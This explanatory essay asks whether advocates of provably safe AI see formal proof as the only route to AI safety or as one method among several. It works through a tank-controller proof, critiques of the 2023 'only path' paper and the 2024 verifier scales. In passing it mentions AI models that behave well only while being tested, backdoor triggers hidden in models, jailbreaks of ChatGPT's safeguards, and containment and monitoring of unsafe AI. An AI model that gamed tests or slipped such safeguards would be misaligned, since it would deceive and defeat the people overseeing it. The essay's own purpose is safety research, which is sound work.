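# Do advocates of provably safe AI see proof as the only path or as one method among several?

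## The methods, the people and what "only path" can mean

Supporters of provably safe AI want developers to deploy advanced AI only with a mathematical proof that it is safe, or with a calculated upper limit on the chance that it does harm. Today, developers mostly train a model, test it, monitor it in use and fix what goes wrong. Four of the best-known supporters of proof are Yoshua Bengio, David "davidad" Dalrymple, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro called the approach the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. A year later, all four co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), in which they called for work on several methods at once. Whether these two positions conflict depends on what "only path" means and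 what the other methods are for.

### A proof about a tank

Suppose a computer controls the inlet valve of a tank that might burst above 10 bar. Once a second, the computer reads a pressure gauge. It closes the valve if the reading is 9.2 bar or more and opens it otherwise.

To prove anything about this controller, an engineer first needs a safety specification, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. Here, the specification is that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. The engineer also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the controller's outputs affect its surroundings. This model needs only three facts: the gauge is never wrong by more than 0.2 bar, the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar per second when the valve is open, and it does not rise when the valve is closed. Without a world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, one can verify only how outputs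 depend on inputs. The engineer could prove that the valve closes at a reading of 9.2, but not that the pressure stays within 10 bar.

The proof applies to any second that begins with the pressure at or below 10 bar. If the gauge shows 9.2 or more, the valve closes and the pressure cannot rise. If the gauge shows less than 9.2, the true pressure is below 9.4, so even the fastest possible rise leaves it below 9.9. In both cases the pressure is still at or below 10 when the second ends, so the same reasoning applies to every later second. A tank that starts within the limit therefore always stays within it, and the proof covers every possible history without anyone running the tank.

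A verifier checks whether a system meets its specification, relative to the world model. Ideally it produces a proof certificate, which is the argument above written out in enough detail for a small, trusted program to check each line. A proof can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. So nobody has to trust the proof's author. An AI whose motives nobody understands could write both the controller and the certificate, and the checker would reject the proof if it were wrong. This is also why a proof need not be about the AI itself. Davidad stressed in a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, that his own programme planned to contain an unsafe AI and prove things about what it produces, not to prove the AI safe.

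Engineers call the whole activity formal verification, and for decades it needed scarce specialists. In November 2026, Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* described how AI and the proof language Lean now automate part of the work.

### How testing differs

The engineer could instead run the tank for a year and see whether the pressure ever passes 10 bar. If it never does, that is evidence only about the conditions that came up that year. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, which suggests that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This inference is weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. For 95% confidence, the car would need to cover roughly three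 million miles without one. The inference also assumes that the road stays the same, but other drivers could become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them.

An advanced AI model may be able to distinguish a test from normal operation, and could then behave well only while someone is testing it. Tanks and cars do not pose this difficulty, since a tank controller, for example, cannot make that distinction.

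Proofs have their own weak spot, the world model. If sludge jams the valve open, the tank bursts even though the proof is valid, because the proof applies only to a valve that closes. A year of running the real tank might have exposed the sludge. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a real-world probability of safety of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-second steps and a one-in-a-million chance of error per second, that lower bound is about 92% for a single day. To raise it to 99.99%, the chance of error has to fall to about one in a billion per second.

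Here, assurance means any justified confidence in safety, and it comes in degrees. A guarantee is a proof or a sound bound that holds under stated assumptions. A bound on the chance of failure is sound if the true chance is never higher than the bound. If the gauge's errors were random, with a small chance of a large one, the engineer could no longer prove that the pressure never passes 10 bar. The engineer could still calculate an upper limit on the chance that it does so within a year, and that limit would also count as a guarantee.

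The tank is an easy case because "10 bar" is a number. For a general-purpose AI, the specification might have to define "harm" and what it means to cause it, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to formalise. The world model might also have to include people.

### The methods that proof competes with, or needs

An evaluation is a set of tests that estimates what a model can do or how often it misbehaves. Developers might send a model a thousand requests for help with a weapon and count the refusals.

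In red-teaming, people or AI systems test a model by playing the attacker and looking for inputs that make it misbehave. A successful attack gives the developer a specific problem to fix, but if no attack succeeds, that may only mean the attackers were not good enough.

Oversight means that people, or AI systems working for them, check a model's work and behaviour. It ranges from an engineer reviewing some of an AI's code to a monitor that reads every action and can stop it.

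Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internals produce its outputs. A network consists of learned numbers, often billions of them, and researchers in the branch called mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithms that those numbers carry out.

Alignment training adjusts a network so that it behaves as people want. In a common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers build a model of people's preferences and then tune the network to produce outputs that the model scores highly.

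Evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring are empirical methods because they rely on observing systems. Alignment training is also empirical when developers judge it by its results. Interpretability is harder to classify because researchers can use it either to look for warning signs, which is observation, or to turn a network into something simple enough to prove theorems about.

### The four advocates

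Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is a professor at the Université de Montréal. According to his website, he is also co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI that is safe by design. His main project there is "Scientist AI". According to Fortune (2026), its purpose is to understand the world and answer truthfully, not to act in it.

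Davidad, a software engineer and mathematician by background, led the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for almost three years. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports that he has handed the programme over to Nora Ammann, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists him as technical advisor.

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-wrote both the 2023 and the 2024 paper. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

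Omohundro, a computer scientist with a doctorate in physics, is founder and chief executive of Beneficial AI Research, as Steve Omohundro's website states.

### Three claims that "only path" can express

The most modest reading of "only path" is that only proof gives a guarantee (the *guarantee claim*). Given the definition above, this is close to true by the meaning of "guarantee", since no number of clean test runs adds up to a proof, and a limit calculated from tests holds only if future use resembles the tests. People dispute how much confidence testing provides and whether that is enough. In a statement on an ARIA page from his time as programme director, Davidad wrote that "promising test results aren't enough; we need quantitative safety guarantees". He was writing about high-stakes cases, and he went beyond the guarantee claim by saying that they need a guarantee.

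The *catastrophe claim* is a forecast that only proof will prevent catastrophe. It follows from the guarantee claim only with the additional premise that systems without a proof will sooner or later fail disastrously. That premise is false for pressure vessels, since plenty of them reach retirement without a proof of safety. The case for believing it about AI is that a clever adversary, unlike steam, looks for gaps in a defence. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves distinguish a world with AGI that merely turns out to be safe from one in which people have very high confidence that it is. Yet they make both claims in their paper, calling proof "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" in the abstract and "likely the *only* way to avoid existential risk" in a later section. The second claim is much stronger, so a reader's impression of their view will depend on which sentence is quoted.

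The *effort claim* is that only proof deserves major effort. It concerns money and people, and it depends on odds and timing as much as on logic. Even someone who accepts the catastrophe claim can reject it. If dangerous systems are two years away and usable proofs are ten, tests and oversight may cover the eight-year gap, and denying them money and people would be foolish. A milder request is also easy to mistake for the effort claim. A researcher who thinks proof gets too little funding may want its share to rise from 1% to 10%, which would leave most of the money with other methods.

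So a person can hold the guarantee claim and reject the other two. The tank's engineer might agree that only the proof guarantees anything, but still expect a well-tested tank to last forty years and spend most of the budget on inspections. A similar combination exists in AI safety. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a research nonprofit that wants safety properties designed in from the start, holds that testing and red-teaming are crucial for finding failures but cannot establish that important classes of problem are absent. This amounts to the guarantee claim. But RESI also describes its research as a complement to evaluation, interpretability and alignment training, which is hard to reconcile with the effort claim.

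### Four jobs for the other methods

When an advocate of proof calls testing or oversight "valuable" or "necessary", we learn little about whether they see proof as the only path unless we know what they think the other method is for. They can give it any of four roles.

A method other than proof can be an *interim substitute*, used only until a proof is ready. For example, a worker might watch the gauge while the engineer finishes the proof. Anyone who expects proofs to replace evaluations of today's largest models sees those evaluations as interim substitutes too.

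A safeguard other than proof can be a permanent extra layer. A sensible engineer keeps a mechanical relief valve in place after the proof is done, in case the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI, with a monitor that watches the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate and a trustworthy backup that can take over and bring things to a safe state.

Another method can be an *ingredient of the proof*. Somebody had to measure the inflow to get the figure of 0.5 bar per second in the tank's world model, because logic alone could not supply it. Tegmark and Omohundro give interpretability this role. They hope that AI tools will extract the algorithms a neural network has learned and convert them into ordinary code that a verifier can handle.

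A method can also be a *rival*, which its supporters offer in place of proof. For example, someone might think that ten years of safe operation, or a sufficiently well-trained AI, makes a proof unnecessary. But a method can compete with one design for provable safety without competing with proof itself. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an alternative to their own scheme in which interpretability tools turn an AI's decision-making into a readable form, and researchers prove guarantees about that form directly, with no separate world model. This alternative competes with their architecture but still relies on proof.

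One method can play several of these roles at once, and how much an advocate concedes by praising it depends on the role. Supporting testing as an interim substitute does not weaken the guarantee claim. Relying on tests as an ingredient does weaken it, because the proof may then rest on wrong measurements. If the true inflow is 0.9 bar per second rather than the assumed 0.5, a tank at 9.3 bar whose gauge reads 9.1 will pass the limit within a second, even though the certificate still passes its check.

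## The 2023 argument that proof is the only path

Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, called proof the "best current technique" for guaranteeing that a system is safe. Two years later, in *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), he called it "the only path that appears to be open to us". He wrote that an AI that learned human morality through reinforcement learning might be safe, but it is hard to see how anyone could become convinced enough to deploy it responsibly. He argued that people need a very convincing argument for safety, and that if this argument is rigorously correct, it is a mathematical proof. The last step needs more support, because many convincing arguments, such as the case that smoking causes cancer, are not proofs.

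In the 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro give a longer argument, which adds an adversary and a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel.

### The argument in five steps

The core of the argument takes up two paragraphs of the paper's eighth section. In outline:

1. A computer has only finitely many states. If some safety property of such a system has no proof, then there must be a way to violate it.
2. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way. If the AGI is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit the flaw.
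3. So humanity needs technology for which a safety proof exists.
4. People who do not have the proof in hand must rely on beliefs and evidence. An adversary can manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence, but it cannot prove a falsehood.
5. So humanity should build infrastructure in which people write the proofs out explicitly and machines check them.

The fifth step would mean rebuilding much of the world's equipment. Software would carry a proof that it meets its specification, an idea the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. Chips would run only code that came with such a proof, and devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers would check a formal rule before acting. Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it by drone. The design software, chips, synthesiser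 and drones would each need a proof to work, so the plot could fail at any of these points.

### What Gödel's theorem contributes

Many different tanks may fit the same list of facts, or axioms. By Gödel's completeness theorem, which applies to standard first-order logic, any statement that is true of everything that fits the axioms can be proved from them in a finite number of steps. So if a statement can't be proved from the axioms, it is false of something that fits them. For example, the facts about the tank in the previous section include that its pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar per second. Without that fact, nobody can prove that the pressure stays within 10 bar, because some tank that fits the remaining facts fills fast enough to burst.

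But the real tank may differ from that one. It may fill slowly and be perfectly safe, in which case the proof is missing only because the axioms leave out a fact. The conclusion that "there must be a way to violate it" follows only if the axioms describe the system so fully that nothing else fits them. Engineers can describe a digital circuit that fully because it has finitely many states, but they cannot do the same for the people and institutions that an AI's outputs affect. So the first step works for a property such as "this program never opens a network connection", but not for "this program never harms anyone".

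For a fully described digital machine, the step hardly needs Gödel. A complete list of every state the machine can reach under every possible input would either contain a bad state or prove that the machine can't reach one.

Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem of 1931 may seem to contradict his completeness theorem. The 1931 theorem concerns axioms about the infinitely many whole numbers. Any consistent set of such axioms that a computer could list leaves some true statements about them without a proof. The two theorems are compatible because the axioms also fit certain exotic number systems in which those statements are false. Omohundro (2015), in *Logic for Safety*, dismissed the unprovable statements as "abstruse constructions that we never want to use in engineering". The point about finitely many states is a better answer because it does not depend on what engineers want.

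Rice's theorem, a similar result about programs, rules out any single procedure for deciding how every possible program behaves. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, explains that this is no obstacle because engineers care about particular programs. Pythagoras' theorem, for example, has a proof even though no procedure settles every mathematical statement.

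### Proofs too long to write

A proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to write down. A system with 300 bits of memory, enough for about 37 letters of text, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a proof that listed the states one by one would have to list about twenty billion states for every atom.

Most useful proofs avoid such lists by exploiting structure, as the tank proof did when it covered every possible history in a few lines. Tegmark and Omohundro also rely on structure. They point out that searching for one proof of length 2n means looking through about 2²ⁿ candidates, while searching for two separate proofs of length n means looking through only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. Similarly, if the 300-bit system splits into ten independent parts of 30 bits each, there are only about eleven billion cases, which a laptop can check.

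Nobody has proved that every safe system splits up so neatly. Omohundro's answer, given in online comments in 2024, is that competent programmers have an argument for why their code works, and a formal proof tends to be only about four to ten times as long as the informal argument. By this argument, a system that somebody designed for reasons they understand should have a proof of manageable length.

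That argument is good for code but poor for neural networks, because nobody chose a network's billions of numbers for reasons they could now write down. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this. They call the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification and expect that powerful systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks, so they want AI tools to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. They expect no loss of performance, because they think a network's power comes from how well it learns, not from how it runs afterwards. Their path therefore requires replacing today's kind of AI rather than proving things about it.

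Peter McCluskey's blog post *Provably Safe AI* (Bayesian Investor, 2023) points out that the plan requires powerful hardware to run only provably safe software, but developers have to run a network to train it, before they have any proof about it. McCluskey thought developers might have to prove that nothing could leave the training run except through the process that checks for safety. He did not know how to build such a system, but he was unwilling to bet that a future AI could not.

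### Flaws that nobody can reach

The second step is that if a flaw exists, an adversary will find it. A lock with a 128-bit key has a flaw in the sense that the first step requires, because nobody can prove that an intruder won't guess the key. But it is still an excellent lock, because an intruder who had tried a trillion keys a second since the Big Bang would have had only about a one in a billion chance of success.

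The natural fix is to ask for a proof that the chance of a break-in is tiny. Tegmark and Omohundro list such proofs among the research problems at the end of their paper, but they do not mention them in their argument in section 8.

A system with too many states for a defender to list also has too many for an attacker to try one by one. But an attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender has to rule out all of them. Attackers also do not search blindly. As Omohundro describes, they look for odd inputs that the designers never considered, such as text so long that it overflows the memory set aside for it. It is therefore reasonable to expect a capable AI to find many flaws in ordinary software, but the reason is our experience of how people write software rather than Gödel's theorem.

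A violation can also be harmless. McCluskey thought that section 8 "goes a bit too far", because a missing proof implies danger only if people ask for exactly the safety properties they need and have unlimited computing power to search for proofs. He expected them to ask for either too much, so that a missing proof would not show that the system is dangerous, or too little, so that a proof would not show that it is safe.

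Omohundro, replying to a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, agreed that choosing the rules is "not at all trivial" and thought it should be one of humanity's main activities for the next decade. But he believed that coarse constraints would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. He may be right, but coarse constraints make the first of McCluskey's two errors more likely, because they forbid many harmless things along with the harmful ones.

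### Evidence comes in with the model

Tegmark and Omohundro write that "the only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof". They are right about one important difference between proof and other evidence. An AI can make a test misleading by behaving well only while it is being tested, but it cannot make a sound proof checker accept a proof of a false statement.

However, a theorem is about a mathematical description, and people need evidence that the description fits the actual machine. One example, from Omohundro himself, is Rowhammer, an attack in which an intruder repeatedly accesses certain memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip, and can then steal secret keys. A program that is provably secure on a chip that stores bits faithfully can still fall to this attack on a real chip. Omohundro would have engineers add the electrical effect to the formal model,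 and have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never access memory in the dangerous patterns. That would deal with Rowhammer, but somebody would still have to discover the next effect of this kind before anyone could model it.

The 2023 paper makes similar admissions in its research problems. An adversary might hack a video camera, so Tegmark and Omohundro want to compare readings from several sensors and find a formal way to make the sensors more reliable. They also want methods for bounding the error when engineers treat a physical device as a computation. McCluskey complained of "mildly conflicting messages" about how much certainty Tegmark and Omohundro were aiming for.

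Cryptography raises the same difficulty inside mathematics. Much of it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do. Omohundro explains that cryptographers add the assumption as an axiom and prove their results from it. He recommends making as few such assumptions as possible and testing them in many contexts, and notes that one branch of cryptography avoids them but is less convenient. But the devices in the 2023 proposal are meant to check digital signatures. If they use standard cryptography, their guarantees will depend on an assumption that people believe mainly because many clever people have tried and failed to refute it, which is much the same kind of support that red-teaming provides.

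So the fourth step overstates the contrast. Proof reduces what people have to learn by observation. This can help a lot, because checking that a chip matches its design is much easier than testing everything a program might do on it. But people always have to observe something, and an adversary can interfere with that observation.

### Safe without knowing it

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that infrastructure could in theory be provably safe without anyone expressing or checking the proofs. But they argue that people would then have to make decisions without guarantees, relying on beliefs and evidence that an adversary could corrupt.

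On this reply, a fully described system is safe exactly when a proof of its safety exists. The third step, that humanity needs technology for which a proof exists, therefore amounts to little more than the undisputed claim that humanity needs safe technology. The argument's only support for written-out proofs is the point about knowledge, which is essentially the one Omohundro made in 2015. That point supports the guarantee claim (that only proof gives a guarantee), but it does not establish the catastrophe claim (that only proof will prevent catastrophe), because a society with safe systems would survive even if its members had only good evidence that the systems were safe.

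The practical conclusion is also milder than the logic might suggest. Tegmark and Omohundro write that provable infrastructure is worth "a fair amount of inconvenience" and possibly great expense. They ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, in a world economy of about $105 trillion. Weighing those costs against the benefits requires an estimate of how likely other methods are to fail, and the paper doesn't give one.

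### Five wordings

The paper contains at least five versions of the slogan, and they do not all make the same claim.

| Place in the paper | Wording | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "The only path to controllable AGI" | Catastrophe claim, if read alone |
| Abstract | "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" | Guarantee claim |
| Section 4, on proof-carrying code | "the only hope for a guaranteed solution" | Guarantee claim |
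| Section 8, opening | "likely the *only* way to avoid existential risk" | Catastrophe claim, with a hedge |
| Section 8, summary | "may be the *only* guaranteed solution" | Guarantee claim, with a hedge |

The title is the hardest part to interpret. Readers who go on to the abstract will take it as shorthand for the claim about guarantees. But the title doesn't mention guarantees, and it denies that any other path leads to control. A reader who sees only the title will reasonably take it as a forecast of disaster, and the authors also write that losing control of superintelligent AI would arguably be humanity's worst mistake ever.

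The summary qualifies the guarantee claim with "may", even though that claim is close to true by definition. The title makes a much more contestable claim without qualification. According to the summary, supporters of other approaches also owe a detailed explanation of how they "guarantee success". Most people who work on evaluations or oversight do not claim to guarantee success, so this demand applies a standard they never accepted.

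None of the five wordings expresses the effort claim, that only proof deserves major effort. Tegmark and Omohundro ask humanity to devote resources to their plan, but they do not propose taking funds from other safety methods. They complain that the whole field of AI safety gets too little money, less than $150 million in 2023 by one estimate, compared with $63 billion for cosmetic surgery.

Three months after the paper, Tegmark presented it in a short talk, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023). He said that against a superintelligent adversary "trying is not enough", and that harm should be impossible according to the laws of physics. The law he then proposed is much weaker. It would ban AGI without provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least", just as companies may not sell a drug without bounds on how many patients will suffer side effects. The paper makes a similar comparison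 with drug approval. This comparison fits poorly with the case against testing, because drug companies get those figures from clinical trials.

### What the paper grants to other methods

Tegmark and Omohundro call alignment training "valuable" but inadequate for human safety. They cite a 2023 result by Wolf and colleagues, who found that training cannot protect a model against hostile prompts if it only makes bad behaviour rarer. They add that careful training by leading companies does nothing about open models that other people modify. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, an anonymous hacker had turned such a system into "Chaos-GPT", with the goal of destroying humanity. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, alignment is at most an extra layer and adds nothing to the guarantee, because a proof can be checked without trusting its author.

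They say that passing evaluations that screen for known risks is "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because it means that a safe system would pass such evaluations, not that anyone needs to run them. A system with a complete proof would pass without anyone checking. They write that "Absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence of its absence", and add that mathematical proofs do provide such evidence.

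Interpretability fares best among the other methods, as a step toward the proof. In his talk, Tegmark described a small demonstration with his colleague Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers. An automatic tool then extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and they used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example. It was also easy because mathematicians already have an exact definition of correct addition. No such definition exists for most of what people want from a general-purpose AI.

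People also have a permanent role in the plan. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to write the specifications, with AI's help, and society to agree on the safety standards. People cannot prove that they have asked for the right thing, so this part depends on human judgement however good the provers become.

### Dickson's objection and Omohundro's answers

The most detailed criticism is *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which appeared on LessWrong in August 2024. Dickson (2024) argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world, and that no engineered system comes with a proof of how it will behave in its physical surroundings. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out design errors in the onboard computer system, but the tool offered no assurance about a defective transistor or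 the landing. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If so, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

Dickson made this argument most forcefully about DNA. He argued that proving a synthesiser will never make anything harmful would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomed formally verified software tools but said they could not substitute for work on AI safety.

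Omohundro replied that nobody needs to model the body. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and sign them cryptographically, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser refuses any sequence without a signature. That is much easier to prove, and it would be useful, since he says anyone can buy a synthesiser without such controls for a few thousand dollars. But it guarantees less than the 2023 paper proposed, which was design software that would reject anything not "provably safe for humans". Dickson had read the paper correctly. Under the new version, the board has to do the difficult biology, and if it approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the synthesiser will make it.

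The two men also differed over how certain a guarantee has to be. Dickson wrote that supporters of proof were promising failure rates of 0%. When a commenter objected that the 2024 joint paper allows for probabilities, Dickson answered that the 2023 paper barely mentions probability before its list of research problems, and that a guarantee of making a bioweapon only 1% of the time is not very interesting. Omohundro conceded that engineers cannot prevent physical failures and can only bound how likely they are and limit the damage. Almost anyone would accept a sound bound of one in a billion, so the remaining dispute is over whether people can calculate such a bound for a machine in the real world.

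Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, explains that a model can be true without being exact. The statement that a temperature will stay below 50 may be correct even if nobody knows what the temperature will be, and a cautious enough set of such statements can support a proof. The tank's limit of 0.5 bar per second is a statement of this kind. The approach is harder to apply when an adversary is looking for ways around the statements. Omohundro had argued that engineers have already built millions of reliable bridges by following rules, and that AI could prove that a new design follows those rules. Another commenter replied that he could easily design a bridge to collapse while following every rule. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every attack open to a "specified class" of adversary,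 but these would not cover attacks that nobody thought to include.

Omohundro was more favorable to testing than the paper's slogans suggest. He called it "great for a first pass" and accepted that test results can bound the error rate when nobody is attacking the system and its uses resemble the tests, but he thought testing inadequate for final deployment among powerful AIs. When someone described an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose developers had proved part of the problem and simulated other parts, he agreed that such mixtures will probably be necessary "for some time", which makes testing an interim substitute in the sense used earlier.

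He replied that critics had the paper's implication backwards. He and Tegmark claim that if a system really has a safety property, then a proof of it exists, and that writing the proof out brings many benefits "if it is practical". They do not claim that formal methods can deliver any safety property people might want. This position is modest by itself, but he also called the approach "not optional", because complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. In a later comment, he wrote that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is "very likely to be unsafe".

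That last sentence could mean either that no proof exists or that nobody has found one. If no proof exists for a fully described system, Gödel's theorem implies that the system is certainly unsafe, so "very likely" is too weak. Only the second reading fits his wording, and the catastrophe claim also needs it as a premise. But the theorem implies nothing about a system just because nobody has found a proof, so on this reading the sentence is a generalisation about complex systems. It is plausible for software that faces skilled attackers. The strongest version of "only path" therefore depends on experience, namely the long record of bugs and break-ins that Omohundro cites, including the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled computers around the world in July 2024.

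Dickson doubted that AI would become good enough to help with the modelling before it became dangerous. Omohundro agreed and called this "our biggest challenge". He expected that the world would rebuild its infrastructure only after large AI-powered attacks had begun. He also ranked the futures he considered safest, starting with a world that never creates AI, followed by one with a pause long enough to build safe infrastructure, one that confines powerful AI to a few regulated government laboratories, and one with tight controls on chips and data centres. He thought it was already too late for all four. So in 2024, Omohundro regarded proof as the only way still available to avoid catastrophe, after humanity had passed up several that he considered safer.

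## How the 2024 joint paper ranks tests and proofs and asks for a portfolio

Before making those remarks in his own name, Omohundro had signed a milder paper in May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with Tegmark, Bengio, davidad and thirteen others. The paper traces its origins to the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Bengio, Tegmark, davidad and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell noticed how similar their plans were. It uses the name guaranteed safe AI for approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give a quantitative safety guarantee. It counts the 2023 "only path" proposal as a central example.

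Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate the paper, said in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the authors share this three-part design but disagree about how to build it. So the paper contains what all four men were willing to sign, and each might have written something different alone.

### Tests and proofs on one scale

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro contrasted proof with evidence. The joint paper instead ranks tests and proofs on a single scale of verifiers, according to how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

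| Level | What the verifier does | What people know when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing quantitative | Nothing they can put a number on |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests | Whether those tests found a failure |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests | The same, in a form that outsiders can audit and compare |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random | The same, for a wider range of cases |
| 4 | Attacks the system automatically from outside (black-box fuzzing) | Whether an automated attacker found a failure |
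| 5 | Does the same while watching the system's internal states (white-box fuzzing) | The same, with better coverage |
| 6 | Searches in a way that would reach every input if it ran forever | An estimate that improves with time |
| 7 | Combines levels 5 and 6, starting where trouble seems likeliest | A better estimate of the same kind |
| 8 | Searches with a formula for its coverage | How much it has not yet covered |
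| 9 | Calculates a sound bound, or finds a proof | An upper limit on the chance of failure, which is zero for a proof |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read | The same, and why it is true |

Today's evaluations and red-teaming fall roughly between levels 1 and 5. A program that keeps simulating the tank controller with random combinations of starting pressure and gauge error is at level 6, because it would try every combination if it ran forever. But after an hour of clean runs, the engineer can't tell whether it has missed a region where the tank bursts. Ammann makes the same point in a 2025 reply to critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. When a guarantee holds only in the limit, nobody can trust a particular estimate, but the estimates become more trustworthy as the computer does more work.

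At level 8, the engineer also knows how much is left. If the program has covered 9,900 of 10,000 combinations, 1% remain. The chance of failure could still be higher or lower than 1%, because the remaining combinations might come up every day or never, and an adversary would look for them. The engineer gets a limit on the chance of failure only at level 9.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that for strong guarantees "we need a verifier at Level 8, 9, or 10". But their formal definition of guaranteed safe AI also accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", which holds only in the limit of unlimited computing and which Ammann places at levels 6 and 7. A system can therefore count as guaranteed safe without a guarantee they call strong. They offer the weaker form mainly for cases where nobody can find a proof or formally define the desired behaviour. It also allows methods such as Bengio's Bayesian one,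 whose estimates should improve with more computing.

On this scale, a test is a weak form of verification rather than its opposite. But the cutoff at level 8 still excludes nearly everything developers do to check their largest models.

### Scales for world models and specifications

The authors rank world models from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no model, and level 1 uses a trained simulator whose inner workings nobody can inspect. A level 2 model is machine-learned but consists of cause-and-effect models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to established scientific models. At level 3, human experts audit the whole model. Level 4 requires a proof that the model follows from the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification covers every possible world.

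The scale for safety specifications runs from 0, for no specification, to 7, for one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want". Human judges who rely on intuition come just above 0, and formal rules for limited properties, such as a robot not hitting anyone, are around the middle.

These scales matter because a verifier's result holds only relative to the model and the specification. A level 9 proof can be flawless and still be about a level 1 simulator that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues expect real systems to mix levels, with strict models of sensors and looser ones of society. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest listing what people might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. This works for a pedestrian,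 whose speed is limited, but it is much harder for someone talking to a persuasive AI, because requiring safety under a long enough list of possible reactions would probably rule out most conversations.

### Necessity beside the portfolio

In the abstract, the authors say they will argue for the "necessity" of their approach and the "inadequacy" of the main alternatives. In the discussion, they call for an "anytime" portfolio of research that ranges from evaluations that take little effort to ambitious proofs. The word comes from computing, where an anytime algorithm can stop at any moment and return the best answer it has found so far. Nobody knows when AI will reach each level of danger, so the authors want the best available protection to be ready whenever that happens. They also recommend defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that one failure does not cause disaster.

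Other methods have two roles in these passages. In the anytime portfolio, evaluations are mainly an interim substitute for proofs, because they are what people will have if dangerous systems arrive early. In defence in depth, they remain as an extra layer even after the proofs exist. Ammann described both roles in The Cognitive Revolution interview. If the crisis came within a year, she wanted people to use every evaluation they had. If it came in three to five years, she wanted something stronger to be ready as well, and she would still add evaluations to it. "We're not saying this is the only method people should work on", she said.

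The authors also use the word "portfolio" in the paper's introduction, but there it refers to the different approaches within guaranteed safe AI. They extend it to evaluations and interpretability only in later passages, so the introduction is poor evidence that they favour a broad mix of methods.

It is consistent to call the alternatives inadequate and still fund them. The authors object that tests cannot provide a rigorous bound. They note that a saboteur could hide a trigger in a model and make it cryptographically hard to find, and that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. These problems do not make tests useless. The scale also ranks methods by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded, and a sensible funder has to consider how likely they are to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of disaster is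 10%. Tests available today would cut it to 6%, and proofs would cut it to 0.1% but have only a one-in-five chance of being ready in time. Funding only proofs leaves an average risk of about 8%, and funding only tests leaves 6%. Funding both leaves about 4.8%, so ranking proofs higher is not enough reason to drop tests.

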